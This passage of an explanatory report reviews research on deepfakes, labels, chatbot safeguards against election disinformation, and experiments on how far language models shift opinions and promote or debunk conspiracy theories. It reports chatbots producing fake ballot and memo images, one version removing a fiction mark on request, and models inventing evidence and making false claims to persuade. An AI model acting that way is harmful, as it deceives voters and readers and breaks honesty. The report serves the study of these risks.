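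The deepfakes also scored at least as well for credibility, and the researchers found no significant difference in how far the two kinds of video changed votes. They could have missed a moderate gap, because if half the participants saw each kind and a fifth of each half changed their vote, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 percentage points. The initiative was also fictional, so participants had no existing loyalties about it, which made their votes easier to move than in a real campaign.

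The real videos were just as persuasive as the deepfakes. This suggests that a campaign could replace a real speaker with a synthetic one without losing persuasiveness, but not that deepfakes are especially persuasive.

Detection programs have trouble with new fakes as well. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested open-source detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online during 2024. The detectors scored 45 to 50 per cent lower than on older academic tests. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Detectors learn to recognise the flaws of the generators in their training data, and newer generators may not have those flaws.

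### Does it help to know?

Labels could identify synthetic content for people who can't spot it. According to KSL, 31 American states had laws on political deepfakes by April 2026, and most of these laws exempted material that carried a disclosure. These exemptions are based on the assumption that viewers will discount a video if they know it is synthetic.

Labeling a written argument as AI-generated does not seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans policy messages written by AI. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to this effect, although nearly everyone who saw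 one believed it. This makes sense, because the strength of a policy argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.

A label on a deepfake tells viewers that the event never happened, but the video can still influence them. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested warnings on fake videos of people confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. The warnings reduced the videos' influence but didn't remove it. Some participants who believed the warning still judged the person partly by the confession. Psychologists have long seen the same effect with ordinary corrections. People can accept and remember a correction and still be influenced by the original claim.

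Viewers also have to notice the label. In 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reading his old social media posts aloud. The American Prospect (2026) notes that the words "AI Generated" appeared in tiny letters in a corner, where many voters might miss them. The label was accurate, but it didn't tell viewers which part was false. Talarico had written the posts but had never recorded himself reading them.

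Teaching people how language models work may do more than labelling each item. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave some participants a game in which they played a model in training, picking the next word and learning which answers earn approval. Others watched a video on the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money from them without stating a cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

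The chatbot's odds of success were 42 per cent lower among people who had played the game. This is a smaller reduction in probability: if the chatbot would have persuaded 50 people in 100 without the game, it would persuade about 37 with it. The confidence interval runs from a 65 per cent reduction in the odds to only 4 per cent, so the benefit could be very small. Success rates also fell for the honest charity appeal, which suggests that the game made people harder to persuade in general rather than only better at resisting manipulation.

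### What chatbots refuse to make

Most people who make synthetic content use commercial products, so these products' safeguards matter even though a determined propagandist can avoid them. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested how popular AI tools handle false claims about American elections. Hendrix (2026) interviewed one of the researchers, Lawrence Norden, in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

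The chatbots did well when the testers only talked to them. The testers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and raised claims about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. All six chatbots disputed every theory, even under repeated pressure. However, a third of the responses contained a factual error, and a third contained a broken link or misleading citation. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

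The testers next asked for help making fake evidence. Every chatbot advised them on how to make it convincing, but most refused to write a hundred prompts for image generators. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, wrote them. It warned that some of the images could lead to civil unrest, and noted that its rules did not list election disinformation as forbidden.

Every image, audio and video tool in the test produced at least some convincing fakes. These included a person stuffing a pile of mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive. Some tools added government seals or real officials without being asked. Refusals were often partial. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a mark showing that it was fictional, but a faster version removed the mark on request. Runway's video tool replaced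 ballots with ordinary mail, but Google's Gemini put the ballots back.

The centre repeated the image tests in October, a few weeks before the midterm elections. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, found real improvement at only one of the companies behind the six generators, OpenAI. Its ChatGPT now answered the test requests with cartoons and had closed the gap between its versions. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. Gemini's pictures had become more realistic and no longer carried a visible watermark, but EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that an invisible one remained. The other generators changed little. The results were mixed, so the title of Ahmed and Doyle's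 article overstates them.

Safeguards don't seem to have tightened much over a longer period either. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* reported that four leading image generators produced election disinformation in 41 per cent of cases. The two organisations used different prompts, so their results don't show a trend. The rules on images of real people have loosened. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that platforms are normalising AI videos of public figures, who were once off-limits.

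The chatbots were also bad at recognising synthetic images. When the Brennan testers asked whether the fakes were authentic, most of the chatbots got it wrong, even with images they had made themselves. Some falsely said a picture showed a real event or credited it to a real photographer. Someone who doubts a picture may well ask a chatbot about it, and a confident wrong answer would leave them worse off than no answer.

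Since 2 August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required companies to attach hidden data to the images they generate and to offer free detection tools. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots don't look for these labels. Gemini was the exception. It read the data, improved its answers and said when the data was inconclusive. But one company's tools can't necessarily read another's labels, and a screenshot usually loses any data stored in the original file, so a missing label is weak evidence that an image is real.

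### When a better fake matters

Older methods of deception are even cheaper. Anyone can put a false caption on a real photograph of a crowd, and no detector will find anything wrong with the picture. In 2019, someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she appeared to slur her words. The video drew millions of views. The misleading headline about a doctor's death after vaccination didn't require faking anything.

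PolitiFact quotes a study finding that AI images "generate less virality than traditional memes". The same article points out that Donald Trump spread the claim that immigrants were being brought in to vote mainly by repeating it in speeches and interviews. People who already trust a speaker don't need a recording as evidence. By October 2024, more than half of Americans told pollsters they were concerned about noncitizens voting.

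Realism matters more for claims that only a recording could support, such as a candidate's private confession. A false caption can't provide that recording, and people would notice a crude edit. Realism also helps when the audience has no time to check, as in New Hampshire, where the fake Biden calls went out just before the vote.

Better fakes can also get past people whose job is to check. The editors who published work by journalists Iran had invented might have rejected it if the English had been clumsy or the author had lacked a plausible background. Norden says garbled text would have given away a fake document a couple of years ago, whereas the writing in the Brennan Center's fake memos was very convincing. An editor or election official would probably have noticed such mistakes, while an ordinary social media user may not have looked closely enough.

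## How far can language models change people's opinions?

Four research teams have run large experiments to measure how far language models can change people's opinions by arguing with them. Their headline figures range from about 3 to 26 points. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the teams compared and which opinions they tried to change.

### Conversation against a fixed text

Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest of these experiments in Science in December 2025. British adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, rated how far they agreed with a political statement, chatted with one of 19 language models, and then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues and were politically balanced. The three studies had 76,977 participants in total, but some people took part more than once, so the number of individuals was 42,357.

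A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 shifted people's opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by 3.6 points more, or 52 per cent. With the older GPT-4o, a conversation shifted opinions 41 per cent more than a message did.

A smaller American project, reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two results may be compatible, since a small experiment can easily miss a gap of 3 points. The British comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. The chats lasted nine minutes on average, while 200 words take about a minute to read, so part of the advantage may come from people getting more argument.

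### Size, training and instructions

Bigger models were more persuasive, though not by much. Researchers usually measure a model's size here by compute, the amount of calculation used in its initial training. Hackenburg and colleagues tested models whose compute differed by a factor of more than 10,000, and persuasion rose by 1.6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 2.1) with each tenfold increase. On that trend, a model with 100 times the compute of the largest ones they tested would be only about 3 points more persuasive.

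*Post-training* made a larger difference. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, its developer trains it further to shape its behavior, such as how long its answers are and how readily it agrees with people. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size but had different post-training. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are thought to be considerably larger.

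The researchers then tried post-training aimed at persuasion. They built a *reward model*, a second model that scores replies, and trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person would eventually change their mind. For each reply, the chatbot wrote at least 12 drafts (20 in the last study), and the person saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

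This kind of selection works only if the drafts differ in persuasiveness. Suppose the true persuasive value of a model's drafts follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of *s* points, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of *r* with the true value. Choosing the top-scoring draft out of 12 then gains about 1.63 × *r* × *s* points over choosing at random. With 20 drafts, the multiplier rises only to 1.87. If *r* is 0.5 and *s* is 1 point, choosing from 12 drafts gains about 0.8 points per reply. If a more consistent model's drafts have a standard deviation of only 0.25 points, the gain is about 0.2 points.

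These values of *r* and *s* are invented, but they fit the pattern in the results. Meta's freely downloadable Llama models started at 7.3 points, and the reward model added 2.3. Commercial models started at 9.8, and it added only 0.6. The researchers suspect that the gain was smaller because the commercial models' drafts were too alike. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect.

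The gain for the smallest Llama model matters most for misuse, because a model that small can run on a laptop, where no company can monitor its use. According to the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, adding the reward model raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

*Personalisation*, which means fitting the argument to what the persuader knows about a person, mattered much less than many people had feared. The fear dates back to Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that advertised "microtargeting" of voters in 2016, and some early AI research seemed to support it. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) found that people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, but these ratings didn't measure whether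 people changed their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues measured that directly. They gave some models the person's starting opinion and reasons and, in the later studies, details such as age, education and party. Personalising increased the change in opinion by 0.43 points on average, and no method increased it by more than 1 point.

Even the models without this information could read what the person typed and respond to it. The experiment therefore measured how much it helped to have information about someone in advance, and it helped only a little. Personalisation helps only if different people respond to different arguments, and participants mostly seem to have responded to the same ones.

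The instructions given to the models mattered more. The researchers told each model to use one of eight approaches, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or presenting plenty of facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, both did worse than that basic instruction.

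*Information density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation, helps explain these differences. Across the eight approaches, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Only the instructions were randomly assigned, so an instruction that produced more claims may also have changed the tone or length of the conversation.

Finally, the researchers estimated what a propagandist could achieve by combining the best model, training and instructions. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations likely to be the most persuasive, then measured their actual effect. The average was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who had initially disagreed with the statement, it was 26.1. The chatbots made 22.5 claims in these conversations, compared with the usual 5.6, and a larger share of them were inaccurate.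 At 0.3 points each, the 17 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points.

### Voters who already have a candidate

Most of the British participants were judging policies, and people hold many of their policy views more loosely than their choice of president. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, December 2025) reports tests of chatbots on voters before three national elections. In the American experiment, 2,306 people placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of the two candidates.

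After the conversations, people who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who had talked to the pro-Harris one. The equivalent gap was 10.0 points in Canada, where the chatbots supported Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and 9.9 points in Poland's presidential race. The Canadian and Polish estimates are less precise, with confidence intervals of about 7.5 to 12.6 and 6.7 to 13.2 points.

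Each of these numbers is the gap between two groups that chatbots pushed in opposite directions, with no neutral group, so they can't be compared directly with the 9.4 points in the British experiments. If the two chatbots were equally effective, each moved people by half the gap, which is about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 in Canada and Poland.

Even so, the American result is large compared with the effect of political advertising. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the realistic effect of advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, four times the effect of video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that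 this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. However, the advertising figures come from earlier experiments with different participants, and an advertisement takes far less of a voter's time.

People with less settled opinions moved much further. Lin and colleagues also had about 500 people discuss a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 who held no extreme view beforehand, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for "yes" ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who talked to one arguing for "no". Strong opponents also moved 14.8 points towards "yes", compared with a control group. American voters had been hearing about Trump for years, and most had probably spent less time thinking about psychedelics.

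In these experiments too, chatbots were less persuasive without facts. When the researchers told them not to use facts or evidence, the gap fell from 10.0 points to about 4 in Canada, and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Testing chatbots and advertisements in the same experiment gives a fairer comparison. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le of Yale University, does this in two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In August 2025 the researchers tested how far four models could change people's opinions on whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The advertisement, a human advocate's video, raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. The same group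 had previously found no clear difference between an older model and advertisements.

Chatbots arguing against a minimum wage increase moved 13.6 per cent of people, compared with 5.9 per cent for a video advertisement. The comparison is less reliable because a fault in the survey showed participants a blank page instead of the video. The researchers instead took the advertisement's effect from their previous experiment and adjusted it for differences between the two samples.

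These percentages are on a different scale from the British ones. The Yale researchers counted each participant as either holding the chatbot's position or not, so someone who moved from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree" counted as a full change. A 20-point effect on this measure can correspond to a much smaller average shift on a scale from 0 to 100.

In November 2025 the researchers tested newer models on people who disagreed with the position the chatbot was defending. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the most answers, at 18.7 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 at 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 at 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 at 11.8. Grok 4 had also come last on average in August. Yet on its release it had scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, so skill at hard exam questions evidently doesn't translate directly into skill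 at persuasion.

The Yale researchers copied the British instruction to use facts and evidence word for word, but unlike in the British experiments, it made no clear difference to how persuasive their models were on average. The effect varied widely between models, as the results from November show.

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
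| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The evidence is stronger for the loss by OpenAI's models than for the gains by Claude and Grok. GPT-4.1 had also fallen in August, from 17.1 points to 12.7, while Claude and Grok had each gained less than 1 point.

The Yale researchers offer two explanations. One is that the teams tested different models. The difference can't be the developer, because the British team got its best results from fact-heavy versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which are also OpenAI models. The other is that Lin and colleagues forbade facts instead of asking for more of them, and a model avoiding facts may argue badly in other ways. That could explain the conflict with Lin and colleagues, but not the one with the British team, which also asked for more facts.

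The Yale researchers also had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. When GPT-5 was not instructed to use facts, it was unusually likely to urge people to act, such as by signing a petition or calling a representative. People's opinions changed more in conversations with more of this urging, while naming sources and quoting numbers had almost no relationship with persuasion. But a chatbot may suggest signing a petition because the person has already been persuaded, so the urging may not have caused the larger changes.

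The two teams also measured different things. A chatbot can make thirty checkable claims without naming a source, so the British count of claims could easily rise while the Yale rating for sources and numbers fell, or the reverse. The instruction probably helps a model that would otherwise use few facts and hurts one that was already doing something more effective. The Yale experiments also covered only two issues, compared with 707 in Britain, so the GPT-5 result might not hold on other subjects.

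### Chatbots against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, directly tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive than a skilled human in conversation, which comparisons with advertisements can't show. From October 2025, they paired paid British participants with either a human or an AI, without telling them which, for a live text conversation about one of ten policy proposals. The researchers instructed the AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to use facts. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

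| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Chose the issues and did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
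| AI | 6 models | Instructions to use facts | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm, and half of them had held about 10,000 conversations or more in their careers. The experts also had a reason to try hard, because the top performer in each expert group won £1,000. Yet no individual debater, tournament winner or ordinary worker had an estimated effect as high as the AI average. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

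The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Their messages became 19 per cent longer, but their persuasiveness rose by an estimated 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The researchers then limited the AI to about 55 words per message and made it wait 92 seconds on average before replying. Its advantage over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

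So the AI outperformed the champions because it could write more, and faster. When limited to human length and speed, it argued about as well as they did and showed no special understanding of the other person that the debaters lacked. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. The limit took about 12 points each off their scores for the strength of the AI's arguments and for how much they had learned, roughly twice the drop in their scores for enjoyment or feeling understood.

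The researchers think the number of claims explains the lead. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limit and about 12 with it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims were more persuasive, and the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The researchers report that coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies a rise from about 3 to fewer than 5. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive than they were. Apparently, either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive or they persuaded people in ways that a count of claims misses. The limit also changed the length and speed of the AI's messages together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.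 Both could matter, because a long message that arrives at once leaves the reader little time to think of objections.

Each extra claim also seems to add less as the number of claims grows. When the AI made 37 claims instead of 12, its persuasive effect rose by 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per extra claim. The earlier experiments found 0.3 points per claim, in conversations that mostly contained far fewer claims. A chatbot that made 100 claims would probably not be three times as persuasive as one that made 37, even if someone read them all.

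The setting favoured the AI in some respects. Humans could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of ready answers would reply faster than the debaters did. Canvassers also usually work face to face, where an AI can't send 300 words in a second and a person's manner may matter more. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, so the results don't show that a chatbot would be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

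### How long the change lasts

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect was still there a month later. Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the effect in the American election experiment lasted for more than a month, but their evidence is less direct because they looked at whether the people who moved most during the conversation were still the furthest from where they had started. When they compared the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups again, the remaining gap in candidate preference was about a quarter of the original and was not statistically significant. The initial gap was only 2.9 points, so what was left would be hard to detect in an experiment of this size.

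The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again, and 2,782 replied. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

About 14 per cent of the AI's effect therefore lasted for most of a year. If people lost 60 per cent of the remaining change every month, as the one-month results might suggest, only 1 per cent would be left after five months. Opinions seem to drift back quickly at first and then much more slowly, although the two follow-ups involved different models and issues. A campaign would gain several times as much from a conversation in the last week before a vote as from the same conversation months earlier.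 None of the follow-ups tested whether repeated conversations make the change last, which matters because many people talk to the same chatbot every day.

### Outside a paid survey

All four teams recruited paid volunteers online, mostly through Prolific. In the contest with human experts, the researchers also removed people who failed a check that they were engaging with the task. Vargiu and Nai point out that people ordinarily encounter many competing messages. The experiments, by contrast, let one side make its case without interruption. If both sides in an election used equally good chatbots on the same voters, much of the effect might cancel out.

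Paid participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. This probably explains little of the result, since the AI's effect was still detectable months later, when people had less reason to remember which side it had taken.

It is less clear what happens when people know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the election experiments, states that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The supplement by Lin and colleagues contradicts this for the American experiment, and it is the better source because it describes the procedure in detail. The researchers told participants that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, and explained the AI's real instructions only afterwards.

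Believing that the AI was neutral may have made people easier to persuade. In Canada, people who trusted AI more before the conversation changed their opinions more, though this result comes from an exploratory analysis. Gallegos and colleagues found that written policy messages kept their effect when labelled as AI-generated, but the labels did not name a sponsor. None of the four teams randomly told some participants that a chatbot was working for a party or a foreign government, which an honest label on a propaganda bot would have to disclose.

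The results for psychedelics and for Trump suggest that chatbots would have the most influence on questions people have barely considered, such as a local referendum, an unfamiliar candidate or an event from that morning. The contest with human experts slightly supports this, since the AI's lead over the humans was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

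The newest models in these experiments date from the first half of 2026, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6. Newer models are probably somewhat more persuasive, but persuasiveness rose only slowly with model size, and longer messages should bring diminishing returns. The effects of post-training are harder to predict. GPT-4o became 3.5 points more persuasive between August 2024 and March 2025 through an update to the existing model. Another update could raise or lower a chatbot's persuasiveness by as much without its users noticing.

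## Do language models spread falsehoods as well as they correct them?

Most experiments on AI persuasion tested political opinions, where neither side has to be wrong. Persuasive chatbots threaten a society's shared facts only if they can also make people believe falsehoods. The first large experiment in this area instead tested whether a chatbot could talk people out of false beliefs.

### Arguing against conspiracy theories

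In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their reasons, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. They then had the participants exchange three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. With some participants, the model had instructions to argue against the theory, starting from the reasons they had given. The others discussed an unrelated topic with it.

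The arguments lowered belief by 16.8 points compared with the control group in the first of two studies, and by 12.3 points in the second. Even people who rated the theory as extremely important to their view of the world moved by 5.8 points. Many psychologists had thought that believers would be hard to persuade with evidence because conspiracy theories meet an emotional need, such as a sense of control. The drop in belief had not measurably faded two months later, whereas GPT-4o's effect on British political opinions more than halved within one month. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims as true and none as false.

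The data published in 2024 had errors. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the journal issued an expression of concern in 2026 after the researchers found that they had screened participants inconsistently. That September, Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 2,044 believers in conspiracy theories, whose belief still fell by about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments, so the finding looks sound even if the exact figures change a little.

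Later experiments tested harder cases. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found that chatbots reduced belief in election fraud among Republicans who had endorsed such claims, most of all among those with the strongest beliefs. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* studied theories that had emerged only days earlier, after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024.

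### Arguing for them

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether language models could persuade people both to believe and to doubt conspiracy theories. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about, meaning they rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. An automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false. In every study except the third, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

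| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Change when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
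| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

With either version of GPT-4o that was free to lie, there was no detectable difference between how much it raised belief in a theory when promoting it and how much it lowered belief when arguing against it. OpenAI's safeguards made no difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where it was instructed to. One participant began 49 per cent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and was 99 per cent sure after a conversation in which GPT-4o made up evidence for this.

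In the first study, large shifts in belief were more common when the model argued against a person's theory than when it argued for it, a difference that does not appear in the averages. Sixteen per cent of people moved by at least 40 points after debunking, compared with 7 per cent after promotion. Promotion mostly persuaded people that a theory might be true, while debunking led a smaller number to give it up almost completely.

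People did not seem to notice that a chatbot was misleading them. In the first two studies, they thought the model promoting the theory gave stronger arguments and more new information than the one debunking it, and they rated the two as about equally biased. However, in the paper's pooled analysis of all four studies, people rated the debunking model higher, so it is unclear which one they preferred.

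The fourth study also included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which followed the instruction to promote a theory only 21 per cent of the time. It usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but the other three companies in the test had not done so.

### When the model may not lie

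In the third study, the researchers told GPT-4o to argue only with accurate claims. Debunking worked about as well as before, but promoting a theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, down from 11.9. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was meant to promote a theory, the model did not do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so it must have risen by nearly 8 points in the other 85 per cent to produce the overall average of 4.6. Slightly less than half of the drop from 11.9 therefore came from the model's failure to comply, and the rest from its weaker arguments.

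The second and third studies recruited different people, and those in the third were 11 years younger on average, which could account for some of the drop. But the third study assigned participants at random, and in that study debunking was more than twice as effective as promotion.

An 8-point rise is still large for a model that mostly kept to accurate claims. David Rand, who worked on both conspiracy papers, explains in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that accurate claims can mislead by omission. For example, a chatbot could truthfully say that NASA lost the original tapes of the first Moon landing and that no stars appear in the photographs, but leave out that broadcasters kept copies and that a camera set for bright sunlight cannot pick up stars. A fact-checker who checked each line of the conversation would find nothing to correct, as with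 the Chicago Tribune's headline about the doctor who died after a vaccination.

### Undoing a false belief

Everyone who had talked to a model promoting a theory then read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and talked to a second chatbot, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first study, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points and left people 5.8 points less convinced than at the start. The participant who had become 99 per cent sure about the chemicals ended at 10 per cent. In the fourth study, people who had heard the case against a theory also had the second conversation, and the debunking effect persisted, so people were not just reversing whatever the first chatbot had told them.

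Few corrections in ordinary life would work this well. This one came within minutes, addressed the exact claims the person had heard, and disclosed that the first chatbot was meant to mislead, which a propagandist's target would not be told. Leaving participants uncorrected would have been unethical, so nobody knows whether a false belief acquired from a chatbot would last two months, as the effect of debunking did.

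### What people would post

In the fourth study, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it, both before and after the conversation. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. Promotion had a much smaller effect. Claude and Grok raised the proportion who would share a supportive post by 8.8 and 8.5 points, though neither increase was quite statistically significant, and Gemini had no clear effect.

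Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, false beliefs from chatbots would spread from person to person less readily than corrections. But no participants posted anything, and people who start out unsure are probably more cautious than committed believers.

### Why persuasive models make more false claims

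With one exception, the British experiments on political issues did not ask models to lie, yet the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. That version was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version, which was less persuasive. When the most persuasive methods were combined, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average.

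The false claims might themselves be persuasive, or they might just be a side effect of making so many claims. Rand favours the second explanation, and told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that has to give many facts eventually runs out of good ones. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one of Meta's Llama models to use made-up information, which did not make it more persuasive. The test was weak, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The full set of experiments supports Rand's explanation better, because models that made more false claims were no more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims.

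False claims seem to help a model persuade when most of the facts support the other side. When GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory under the accuracy rule, its persuasive effect fell by about a third. On most policy questions, both sides have plenty of accurate arguments, so inventing false ones adds little. Even for conspiracy theories, a higher share of false claims did not always produce a larger effect. Claude raised belief more than Gemini did, though its share of false claims was less than half of Gemini's.

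In election experiments by Lin and colleagues in the United States, Canada and Poland, models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the opponent, although all were instructed to be fact-based. Vargiu and Nai attribute this to imbalances in what the models learned from their training text. If that text contains more false claims in support of right-wing candidates, the models may repeat them.

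The way the researchers measured accuracy could also contribute to the gap. In the published peer review of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee asked whether a fact-checker can assess a claim that Trump managed the pandemic effectively. If the checking system counted such opinions as errors, it could have marked one side down more than the other. The study also included only one right-wing candidate from each of three countries, so the gap might reflect those candidates more than the right in general. Another referee noted that accuracy was unrelated to persuasive success, so the extra false claims apparently did not give the right-wing chatbots an advantage.

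### AI-written propaganda

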